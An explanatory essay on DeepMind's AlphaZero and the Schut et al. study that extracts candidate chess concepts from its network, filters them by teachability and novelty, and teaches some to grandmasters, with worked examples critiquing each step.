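# Teachability to human experts as a test of new machine concepts

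## AlphaZero, its concepts, and the question about human learners

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It became stronger at chess than any human without training on human games, which makes it a natural place to look for chess knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's neural network, discarded most of them using automatic tests, and taught some of those that passed to four of the world's best grandmasters. All four then did better on new puzzles. Interpreting that improvement is harder than it looks, and requires knowing a little about how AlphaZero works and what "concept" means for a neural network.

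### How AlphaZero learned and how it plays

Older chess engines had human knowledge written into them. Stockfish, the 2016 computer world champion, scored a position by adding up hand-written features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped these features and gave AlphaZero the rules of the game and a neural network with random initial settings.

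The network takes a position and returns move preferences, p, which give a probability for each move, and a value, v, which estimates the game's outcome from −1 for a loss to 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. AlphaZero combines the network with a tree search, which repeatedly examines sequences of future moves, called rollouts, from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves with a high preference, a high estimated value and few previous visits. Better moves receive more visits, and the visit counts determine which move AlphaZero plays.

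Training uses the same machinery. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, and the final result z and the search's own distribution over moves, π, become the lesson. An update then adjusts the network to shrink

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the position value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move preferences towards what the search settled on. Since the search usually picks better moves than the bare network would, the network is always chasing a slightly stronger player, and each improvement in the network improves the next round of searches.

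In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training and won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a 1,000-game match in which it won 155 games and lost six. AlphaZero examined some 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish roughly 60 million, so its advantage over Stockfish probably lies in what the network has learned. But by DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of moves per decision, while a grandmaster considers hundreds. Some of its edge over humans could therefore be plain calculation, and its results alone cannot establish that it knows anything about chess that grandmasters don't.

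Training also leaves a trail of weaker AlphaZeros. In the runs that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined, the system saved a copy of the network every 1,000 steps over a million steps. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Checkpoints can play one another, and the usual measure of the difference in strength is the Elo rating. A gap of d points predicts that the stronger side will average

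1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, with a draw worth half a point. When McGrath and colleagues set the checkpoint from step 128,000 against the one from step 64,000 in sharp, tactical openings, the later one won 53.7% of the games and drew 33.8%. That is a score of 0.71, or a gap of 152 points.

Schut and colleagues chose positions to study using two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 Elo points apart. By the Elo formula, the stronger version should have an average score of about 0.61 per game against the weaker one. A footnote in the preprint gives 0.68, but that would require a gap of about 130 Elo points, so it is probably a slip. A gap of 75 points is still a real difference at this level, where frequent draws compress the rating scale.

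### Activations and directions

The network receives a position as a block of numbers, and a series of layers computes new blocks from it. The numbers these layers compute are called activations. Each of the 20 main layers outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board, and none is labeled with what it represents.

Researchers can treat the 16,384 activations as the coordinates of a point, so that every chess position becomes a point in a 16,384-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each activation, and a position's score is the sum of its activations multiplied by their weights. With only three activations, for example, the direction (1, 0, 2) would give a position with activations (3, 5, 1) a score of 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. If a direction gives high scores to positions where the king is exposed and low scores to positions where it is safe, researchers would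 take that direction to represent the concept of king exposure and call it a concept vector.

This assumes that networks encode concepts as directions, which Schut and colleagues grant is a strong assumption. A network could encode a concept in a way that no weighted sum recovers, and a search for directions would then miss it. Researchers still rely on the assumption because they have found directions for quite complicated concepts in many kinds of network.

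### What probing found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was a good test of whether such directions would appear at all, because it was not trained on human data. Earlier networks with recognisable concepts had trained on human text or human-labelled pictures, so they may have only learned the concepts of the people who made the data.

McGrath and co-authors, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, started from concepts chess players already have. They expressed each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for the bishop pair, for instance, returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took functions for concepts such as mobility and king safety from Stockfish's evaluation code and wrote 116 more.

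They then drew positions from 100,000 human games, fed them to AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. For each concept they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of activations that approximates the function's value as closely as possible while using few activations. The network stayed fixed. They repeated the fitting for every layer and for many checkpoints, and scored each probe on 30,000 positions outside its training set. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average or, for a yes-or-no concept, tossing a coin. They also fitted probes to the raw board input and to an untrained network, because if a probe can predict a concept from either of these, predicting it from the trained network is no evidence that AlphaZero learned it.

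Probes recovered many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, including whether the opponent threatened mate in one. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, a complicated quantity, was almost undetectable early in training, but by step 64,000 a probe on the tenth layer scored above 0.75. Many concepts became detectable around step 32,000, close to when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves began to change quickly. In a separate test, the team predicted the position value v from piece counts alone, and the best-fitting weights for the pieces converged on roughly the values that beginners learn from books.

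I'd not want to lean on any single score, though.

A probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that AlphaZero uses it, and the probe may instead be detecting a correlated feature. At every layer, probes scored poorly on the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, and near zero on a few other concepts. McGrath and colleagues suspect that requiring sparse probes was part of the cause, since pawns are numerous and scattered.

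### Why probing cannot find an unknown concept

Someone has to write a function for a concept before anyone can fit a probe for it to a network's activations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines concepts as "prespecified functions". A concept that nobody has can't be probed this way, because there is no function to supply the values.

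An unknown concept would at most leave a trace in what the known concepts fail to explain. But such a residual could also arise because the probe is too sparse, the encoding is tangled, or the function represents the human concept poorly. When a residual can be interpreted, it tends to be in familiar terms. The probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation included twelve positions that it rated too favourably for White, and White could take Black's queen in all of them. This is probably because AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little in the middle of an exchange, whereas Stockfish does this in a separate part of its code. The finding reveals a difference between the two engines, but the concept involved, an exchange of queens, is already familiar to any club player.

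There were hints that the network had also learned concepts not on the list. For most concepts, the scores stopped rising about halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list covered only the earlier layers. They also split activations into recurring components without using a list of concepts, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. They end their paper by asking whether one can go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

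### What machines know and what humans know

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) takes up the closing question of the probing study. Five of its six authors had also worked on that earlier study. The paper represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H is what humans know, meaning their concepts and the abilities those concepts give them, and M is the same for machines. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, and probing for human concepts can only search there. H−M is what only humans know, and M−H, which the study set out to explore, is what only machines know.

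Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge, so M−H can include even a new combination of familiar chess ideas.

The boundary between M−H and H also moves as people learn. Their standard example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move stunned the commentators, but players at all levels have since studied it, according to Silver and colleagues, so whatever idea lay behind it has presumably been passing into H for a decade. Successful teaching deliberately moves a concept from M−H into the overlap.

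Teaching a concept that has no name is a problem in its own right. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, argue for coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn. The chess study taught through examples instead of words, much as a chess coach gives a pupil a set of puzzles on one theme.

The study hypothesizes that M−H exists and can be taught to humans. These are separate claims, since M−H could be non-empty and still contain only things that no person can learn. Schut and colleagues use the teaching as evidence for both, writing that they validate the hypothesis by teaching new concepts to grandmasters. A numerical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human ones also provides evidence that M−H exists, but the study relies a good deal on the grandmaster results.

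### The question in two halves

A human's learning a concept does not by itself show that the concept is new, because people also get better at using concepts they already know. A grandmaster who solves more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions may have learned something that only the machine knew (M−H), or may have improved at something humans already knew (H). Choosing world-class grandmasters as pupils helps, because they are near the limit of what humans know about chess, whereas an idea that is new to a club player is often familiar to a master. It is debatable whether this is enough to establish that a concept is new.

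An alien concept is one that a machine uses but human experts cannot learn, in practice or in principle. If M−H contains any alien concepts, a test that requires human experts to learn a concept will reject them all, however useful they are to AlphaZero.

That second worry needs care, because the study taught its concepts in two stages and used only the first to filter them. Schut and colleagues first taught the concepts to an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint, the AI student. They dropped those that did not count as teachable to it, then used a measure of novelty to remove some of the rest. The grandmasters came afterwards, for what the study calls "final validation", and no concept was dropped because a grandmaster failed to learn it.

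So a concept that no human could learn could in principle have passed the student filter, provided a weaker AlphaZero could learn it. A grandmaster taught that concept would then not have improved. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues warn that teaching an AI agent "may be inherently different from teaching humans".

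## How the candidate chess concepts were found and filtered

Schut and colleagues began by looking for positions where AlphaZero seemed to have learned something that a slightly weaker version, rated 75 Elo points lower, had not. Schut's Oxford doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes this step most fully. The team had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of standard openings, because once trained it always plays the same way from the same start on the same hardware. They kept a position if the two versions preferred different moves and the choice changed the stronger version's evaluation. This left 3,974 positions, about three per game.

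Both versions came from the end of training, when AlphaZero was already stronger than any human, so their disagreements are unlikely to be about basic chess. But a disagreement only suggests that a concept is involved, since the weaker version may just have misjudged an exchange. The selection also leaves out positions involving any superhuman concept that AlphaZero learned early enough for both versions to have mastered it, because they would agree on the move.

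### From a search tree to a concept vector

For each position, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search and compared the rollout it chose with inferior rollouts, which the search had examined but given a lower value or fewer visits. They reasoned that AlphaZero might prefer a rollout because it contains more of something, such as piece activity, or less of something, such as the danger of losing a piece. The two rollouts might also be about equally good and the choice arbitrary. To exclude arbitrary choices, they ignored pairs of rollouts with similar values and visit counts. The preprint's appendix gives the cut-offs as 0.20 in value, on a scale from −1 to +1, and 10% in visits.

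They then looked for a vector v that scores the chosen line at least as high as the inferior ones at every depth. Many vectors will do this, so they took the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every depth t and every branching point j

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) for the activations t moves into an inferior line that leaves the chosen one after j moves. The number of weights, d, is 16,384 in the layers searched. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on an answer that is only locally the best. When the chosen line contains less of something, the inequality reverses, which is equivalent to flipping the sign of v.

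A network with only two activations is enough to show how this works. Take one inferior line and two depths:

| | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Depth 2 | (5, 3) | (1, 2) | (4, 1) |

The formula as printed has a trivial answer, v = (0, 0), which satisfies every inequality and has a norm of zero. A working version has to exclude this answer, for example by requiring the chosen line to lead by at least 1. With that margin, v = (a, b) must satisfy 2a − b ≥ 1 and 4a + b ≥ 1. The vector (1, 1) satisfies both with a norm of 2, but (0.5, 0) has the smallest norm. It gives the chosen line scores of 2 and 2.5, against 1 and 0.5 for the inferior line, and gives the second activation zero weight. Minimising the vector's ordinary length would instead give (0.4, −0.2), which uses both activations. The L1 norm tends to set weights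 to exactly zero, and the team wanted sparse vectors because they think of a concept as minimal.

In the real problem, the inequalities barely constrain the concept vector. The rollouts were 5 or 10 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and the last branching point came five moves before the end. Even at depth 10, with one inferior line at each branching point, at most 60 inequalities constrain 16,384 weights. Many unrelated vectors could separate the same lines, and AlphaZero may not rely on the sparsest of them. The team added inferior lines at several branching points to reduce this noise. They still expected many of the resulting vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to just one position, so they used the filters described next.

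The search for candidate concepts covered layer 19, the last of the network's main layers, and layer 23, which is in the part that produces move preferences.

The team also tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They found vectors using 80% of the examples and measured how often the inequalities held on the rest. In layer 19, the inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of puzzles sorted by theme), and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation features. The last result is less impressive, since a random vector would get a single comparison right about half the time.

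Schut also tested whether AlphaZero uses these directions, which probing doesn't show. She nudged the network's activations along a theme's vector and checked whether its preferred moves then solved more of that theme's puzzles. Nudging could increase the number solved, and vectors that scored better on the held-out examples gave larger gains. This is good evidence for the method when there are labelled examples to learn from. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) also used labelled examples when it applied the same kind of inequality to a different chess network to find human concepts. An unknown concept has no labelled examples, so its vector has to be found from a single position and the search tree below it.

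### Prototypes and the definition of a concept

A vector found from one position is of little interest unless it also applies to others. To find such positions, the team sampled 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and ran the search on each. A position became a prototype of the concept if the vector gave its chosen rollout a score at least as high as an inferior rollout's at every depth. With the vector (0.5, 0) from the example above, a position would qualify if its first activation was 3 and then 6 along the chosen rollout, and 2 and then 4 along the inferior one. It would fail if the inferior rollout reached 7 at the second depth.

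In one prototype from Schut and colleagues, White has a strong attack on the kingside, and most players would continue it by capturing with the rook, Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays the quiet queen move Qc1, which prepares to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

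Passing the inequalities is weak evidence that two positions share an idea. If each inequality were a coin toss, five would all hold by chance once in 32 times, and more than 900 of the 30,000 positions would qualify. With ten inequalities, about 30 would. Activations at neighbouring depths are correlated, so the real number of chance passes could well be higher. The researchers therefore used teaching to test whether a set of prototypes belongs together.

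Teaching was already part of the paper's idea of a concept. The paper defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge". Knowledge is information that someone can use to solve a task. For example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out beaks on birds. A unit is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. The paper says that there are many ways to make this definition operational. The one used in the paper is to show that the concept can be transferred to another agent and help it solve a task. When the paper introduces the filter, it calls teachability a key aspect of a concept.

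Under this definition, a direction in AlphaZero's network that improves its play but cannot be transferred to any learner is not a concept. AlphaZero's concepts are therefore teachable by definition, and the empirical question is whether any of the candidate vectors meet the definition. The learner can be "another AI agent or person", so a concept that only machines could learn would still qualify.

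The claim of minimality is the weaker of the two, because sparsity is little more than a convenient proxy for being a single "unit". A vector with few non-zero weights is minimal in terms of the network's activations, but an idea that is simple for a chess player may be spread over thousands of them, and a single activation may respond to several unrelated things.

### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

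The AI student had to understand chess without knowing the concept. The team measured a checkpoint's ignorance of a concept by how often it preferred the same move as AlphaZero:

agreement = prototypes where both prefer the same move / prototypes tested

The student was the latest checkpoint whose agreement was below 0.2. Both sides of the comparison use only the network's move preferences, without search.

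The team then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusted the student's network to bring its move preferences closer to AlphaZero's. For each training position, the quantity to minimise was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Σ p(move) · log( p(move) / q(move) )

where p is AlphaZero's probability for a move, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all moves. If AlphaZero gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.58. It falls to zero when the two distributions match. The student therefore learns how AlphaZero rates every move in the position, which is a richer lesson than the best move alone. It never receives the concept vector, whose only role is to select the positions.

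After 50 passes through the training set (the preprint's appendix gives 5), the team measured agreement again on the test prototypes. The student had not trained on these, so it could not score well by memorising answers. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) applies a similar standard to explanations in words, scoring them by how well the motifs they describe generalise to new positions. Language models asked directly for explanations did surprisingly badly, often relying on surface features of the board.

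A weak student will probably improve with almost any lesson from a much stronger teacher. So, as a control, the team trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and tested all the students on both prototypes and random positions. They chose AlphaZero's games because the play is stronger than in human games and the positions are closer to what the network normally trains on.

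Schut and colleagues plot learning curves for six concepts, three from layer 19 and three from layer 23, using a student from step 16,000 of AlphaZero's training. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on its held-out prototypes than students trained on random positions. By the end, the student matched AlphaZero checkpoints from steps 64,000, 96,000 and 224,000 on the layer 19 concepts. On the layer 23 concepts, it matched the step 128,000 checkpoint twice and the step 256,000 checkpoint once. Self-play from step 16,000 would have taken another 48,000 to 240,000 steps to reach the same levels. These comparisons cover only moves on each concept's prototypes, so they do not show that the student was as strong as those checkpoints overall.

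These curves also show that students trained on prototypes did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. If the prototypes taught one specific concept and little else, training on random positions should have worked better for that test. Prototypes seem to make better lessons in general, perhaps because the inequalities favour positions where AlphaZero's plan differs sharply from the alternatives. Some of the improvement on the held-out prototypes is therefore probably general improvement at chess.

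Some evidence suggests that the rest is specific. Schut linked concepts that tend to appear in the same positions, trained students on one concept, and tested them on others. Compared with students trained on random positions, they gained significantly more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. She shows this for two concepts, testing each against five linked and five unlinked ones. The test is small, but it is a better control than random positions because there is no obvious reason a general improvement at chess would be greater on linked concepts.

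The amount of training the student has had also matters. When McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's checkpoints, they could detect many human concepts only from around step 32,000. If the two training runs are comparable, a student from step 16,000 still lacks a lot of ordinary chess knowledge and could improve on a set of prototypes by learning something that any strong club player knows. Passing the student filter therefore doesn't show that a concept is new to people. The separate novelty score was meant to measure that.

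### What the 97.6% figure counts

For the student filter, Schut and colleagues selected the latest checkpoint with agreement below 0.2 as the student, "resulting in 97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". This wording attributes the loss to the choice of student, which comes before any teaching, rather than to AlphaZero failing to teach those concepts to a weaker version of itself.

On a literal reading, the researchers dropped a concept when they could not find a student that knew little enough about it to be taught. Even weak checkpoints would then often have chosen AlphaZero's move in the concept's prototype positions, so the concept would have been dropped for being too easy.

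But that reading assumes a limit on how early in training the student could be taken from, because the rule could not have removed concepts otherwise. In a typical position with around thirty legal moves, an untrained network would match AlphaZero's choice only a few per cent of the time, so without a limit the team could have found a student below 0.2 for almost any concept. All six plotted students come from step 16,000, which would fit a limit at that point, but this is a guess.

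Failed teaching may also be part of the figure. The researchers present the whole procedure as a way to select teachable concepts, and a vector whose prototypes had nothing in common would presumably not have helped a student on the test set. The article's description of the filter gives no pass mark for how much a student had to improve. Other vectors may have had too few prototypes to fill a training set and a test set. Any of these explanations could account for most of the 97.6%, and they say very different things about AlphaZero:

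| Reason for removal | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Every eligible checkpoint already agreed with AlphaZero on at least 20% of the prototypes | Much of the concept was learned early |
| The student did not improve on held-out prototypes | The concept was not teachable to that student, or the vector was noise |
| The vector had too few prototypes | The vector fitted little beyond its original position |

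Neither the preprint and its appendix nor the article's main text includes a breakdown, and Schut repeats the sentence almost unchanged in her account of the filter. Outsiders cannot reconstruct one because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the researchers could not share them.

The number of candidates is also uncertain. Keeping 2.4% would leave about 95 concepts if each of the 3,974 positions gave one vector, or about 190 if each gave one vector per layer. The article plots novelty scores for 120 concepts from layer 19 alone. If those 120 had already passed the student filter, the second count fits better.

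The 97.6% figure therefore does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is hard to teach. The rejected vectors may include concepts that a weaker AlphaZero could not learn, but they could equally be mostly easy concepts and accidental vectors. There is stronger evidence that, for some of the vectors that passed the filter, a student trained on some prototypes did clearly better on other prototypes.

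### What the search cannot find

The search misses nonlinear concepts, which no weighted sum of activations can recover. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two activations is on, at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any weights a and b, the points where the concept is present score a and b, and the points where it is absent score 0 and a + b. Both pairs of scores add up to a + b, so no vector can score both points where the concept is present above both points where it is absent. Schut and colleagues argue that linear vectors were still enough to find useful concepts.

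Sparsity narrows the search further. If AlphaZero spreads a concept thinly over thousands of activations, minimising the L1 norm will tend to miss it and select a few activations that happen to separate the same lines. McGrath and colleagues suspected that their sparse probes had a similar weakness.

The inequalities also have to hold at every depth, which is hard for a long plan to satisfy. A player may retreat several pieces to bring them back on better squares, and piece activity then falls before it rises. A vector for piece activity would score too low in the first few moves of the chosen line, and the method would reject it even though the plan was meant to increase piece activity. The lines are also at most ten moves long, five by each side, which may be too short for an idea that takes longer to produce a benefit.

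Finally, the method looks for one concept per plan, while a good chess plan often involves several. Suppose a plan gains space at the first depth, raising one activation by 1, and wins a pawn at the second, raising a different activation by 1. With the same margin as before, the smallest vector that satisfies both inequalities is (1, 1), a blend of space and material that may not correspond to any concept AlphaZero uses. If both activations rose by the same amount at both depths, a vector using either one alone could satisfy both inequalities, and the method would not favor the one that motivated the plan. The researchers described this as a limitation and hoped that comparing lines from several branching points would make such blends less likely.

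*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, a 2024 follow-up, tries to separate the components of a plan in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each set of activations using only a few directions from a large dictionary, so one plan can involve several directions. It still contrasts good lines of play with inferior ones, but it trains the dictionary to bring out the features that distinguish them.

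## What it means for a concept to be new, and how newness was measured

The student filter doesn't show whether people already know a concept, so Schut and colleagues tested for newness separately. How well they succeeded depends on which of at least four senses of "new" we use.

### Four senses of "new"

In *Computer models of creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically novel if it is new to the person who has it, however many people have had it before. For example, a child who works out unaided that two bishops cover squares of both colours has had a psychologically novel idea.

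A concept can also be new to all humans, which Boden calls historical novelty. *Creativity in a nutshell* draws the same distinction but adds the qualification that nobody else has had the idea so far as we know. This qualification matters in chess, where databases record millions of games but very little of what players considered and rejected. AlphaGo's move 37 in 2016, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as having "defied centuries of conventional wisdom", was new to all humans in this sense.

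A concept can also be new because it combines known ideas. Boden's 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, in Maria Manuela Lopes's summary, treats combination as one of three types of creativity. AlphaGo's Move 37 is arguably an example. Go players already called that kind of move a shoulder hit, and the surprise was that AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge.

Finally, a concept may be new because existing terms can't express it. *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes Boden as saying that the rules that describe or produce familiar ideas can also do so for a "merely novel" idea, but not for a genuinely original one. Hewitt and colleagues' position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), takes a similar view of machine concepts, arguing that even a network's notion of sentiment probably differs from ours in ways that another person's would not.

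Taken literally, this last sense excludes every concept vector, because listing a vector's 16,384 weights describes it exactly. Players can't use such a list during a game, so a better version would be that no description in their existing terms lets them recognise the concept in a new position. People could still refer to the concept by a number. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is determined by some function of the machine, and gives "superhuman chess strategy concept 37" as one example. People can show that they understand such a concept by predicting its value for new positions.

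An inexpressible concept is not necessarily new to humans. Strong players often recognise a kind of position without being able to say what they have recognised.

### Where the study's examples fall

In one of the study's puzzles, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king.

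Schut and colleagues write that provoking pawn weaknesses with bishop moves "is not new". They see something potentially new a few moves later in one of AlphaZero's lines, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and goes on developing pieces. White stands better because Black's pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost. Queen sacrifices are also in the textbooks, so at most the combination of the two ideas is new.

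In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to push a pawn to b4 with the king behind it on b1. The grandmaster called this "not natural", which suggests that the plan breaks a rule of thumb but that ordinary chess language can describe it well. In a puzzle for a different concept, a grandmaster called a bishop move to b4 "something new". This remark is good evidence that the idea was new to that player, but weaker evidence that it was new to everyone.

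Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is somewhat subjective, and that any complex new concept may be closely related to general ones such as material sacrifice or long-term structural weakness. They argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. That seems right, but this standard is easy to meet. Most well-played games contain a known idea in an arrangement nobody has seen before. Without some account of how different the application must be, nearly all of these games would count as containing a new concept.

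Schut's team linked one concept to another wherever the first's strength across positions helped to predict the second's, at the 5% significance level. The team used these links when testing students on related concepts, and they also connect the discovered concepts to human-labelled ones. The concept behind the bishop move to g5 is linked to space and to recapturing pieces. But the graph contains 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%, so almost any concept would be linked to something familiar. The links also show only which concepts vary together, and a concept can vary with space without space being part of what defines it.

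None of the examples is clearly impossible to express in words. Schut and colleagues suggest that "a truly novel concept may require a new corresponding term", but they admit it is not obvious what the two puzzles above have in common. The examples don't show whether AlphaZero has a single idea here that can't be put into words or the concept vector grouped two positions that share very little.

### The rank comparison

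To avoid relying on verbal descriptions, Schut and colleagues compared how AlphaZero's network represents positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. They took 17,184 positions from each, recorded the activations at a given layer, and stacked them into a matrix with one row per position. The rank of such a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the first two. They informally treat the rank as a proxy for the number of concepts.

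| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have the higher rank by 412 (about 5%) at layer 19 and by 227 at layer 23, so the team searched those two layers for concepts.

AlphaZero's sampled positions therefore span at least 412 directions at layer 19 that the grandmasters' positions do not. The number could be far larger, because a rank gives only the number of directions, not which ones they are. The two ranks add up to 16,126, which is less than 16,384, so based on the ranks alone, the two sets could have no direction in common. The grandmasters' games could also span thousands of directions that AlphaZero's games do not.

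The gap could arise because AlphaZero reaches more varied positions. The researchers argue that something else must explain it, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input, 728 against 730. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a more varied set of positions can have the same input rank. Suppose the input has two numbers, and a layer passes both on and adds a third activation that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. One set of positions contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains those and (1, 1). Both sets have an input rank of 2. At the layer, the first set still has rank 2, but the second has rank 3, since its rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The extra direction comes from an extra combination of familiar inputs and need not reflect a new idea about how to play.

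The sample of 17,184 positions is also small. It has more positions than there are dimensions, so its size doesn't limit the rank, but a feature that appears in one position in 100,000 will probably be missing from it. The earlier probing study used 100,000 human games. The published table gives one figure per layer with no spread over repeated samples, so it's hard to tell how stable a 5% gap is.

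### The novelty score

The rank comparison concerns whole collections of games, so the team needed another measure for individual concepts. They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix. This standard technique produces a list of perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how much of the data each accounts for. They then rebuilt the concept vector as closely as they could from the first k directions on each list, and compared the squared errors:

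novelty score = error using k human directions − error using k AlphaZero directions

A positive score means AlphaZero's directions rebuild the vector better. The team used the same k on both sides because using every direction would favour AlphaZero's longer list. They accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried.

The printed formula has mismatched dimensions. With positions as rows, the decomposition vectors in the formula have 17,184 entries, one per position, while a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384. The subtraction works only with the decomposition's other set of vectors, which span the space of activations, so the team presumably used those.

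A network with three activations is enough to illustrate the rule. Let e1, e2 and e3 be the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose the human list is [e1, e2] and AlphaZero's list is [e3, e1, e2].

| Concept vector | k | Human error | AlphaZero error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
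| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The rule accepts (0.6, 0, 0.8) and rejects (0.8, 0, 0.6) because the second vector's score at k = 1 is negative. But the rejected vector also has a component of 0.6 along e3, which no combination of human directions can reproduce. The rule therefore penalizes a concept that adds something new to a very familiar idea, which is roughly how Schut and colleagues describe their best examples.

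The test can also be too lenient. Suppose the human list were e1, e2, e3. The vector (0, 0, 1) would then score 1 at k = 1 and k = 2, and 0 at k = 3. If the largest k tried were 2, the concept would pass as new even though human games fully contain its direction. Unless k runs to the end of the human list, a positive score may only mean that the direction is more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human games.

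The novelty score removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the student filter. Together the two filters kept a little under 2% of the candidates. The 27.1% can't be based only on the 120 layer 19 concepts whose scores the article plots, since removing 32 of them would give 26.7% and removing 33 would give 27.5%. It probably includes layer 23 as well.

It is not very surprising that nearly three-quarters of the concept vectors passed, because they came from AlphaZero's games, which favoured directions prominent in those games. A useful control would score vectors for concepts that people have already labelled, or vectors found by the same method in grandmasters' games. If most of those failed, passing would be much stronger evidence that a concept is new. The paper's account of the novelty score includes no such control.

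### Positions played and things known

Both lists of directions come from AlphaZero's network. When the team fed it positions from human games, its activations depended only on the board, not on what the players had been thinking. The score therefore compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, which are only loosely related to their knowledge.

This can make an unknown concept look known. For example, a grandmaster game might reach the position from the previous section, where only the quiet queen move Qc1 keeps White's advantage, and White might miss it and capture on h5. The network's activations for that position are the same whether or not White sees the whole plan, so they still enter the human matrix and make the concept slightly more likely to fail the novelty test.

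The opposite error seems more likely to me, because people understand many moves that they choose not to play. In one of the preprint's puzzles, AlphaZero pushes a pawn to g4 and forces a draw. The grandmaster understood the move completely but said that "practically no one would play it", because other moves also draw and give the opponent a chance to go wrong. Schut and colleagues also note that players with an advantage often simplify to secure the win, whereas AlphaZero's training does not penalise slow wins. Its games will contain long manoeuvres that people rarely play because of the time and energy they take. Some of these may score as new even though people merely find them impractical.

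The score is useful as a filter because it avoids subjective verdicts. Experts asked whether an idea is new would disagree, and their answers would depend on how someone described it. The study's method also produces no description to show them. Anyone who computes the score from the same data gets the same result, and the team can score every candidate before asking for a grandmaster's time.

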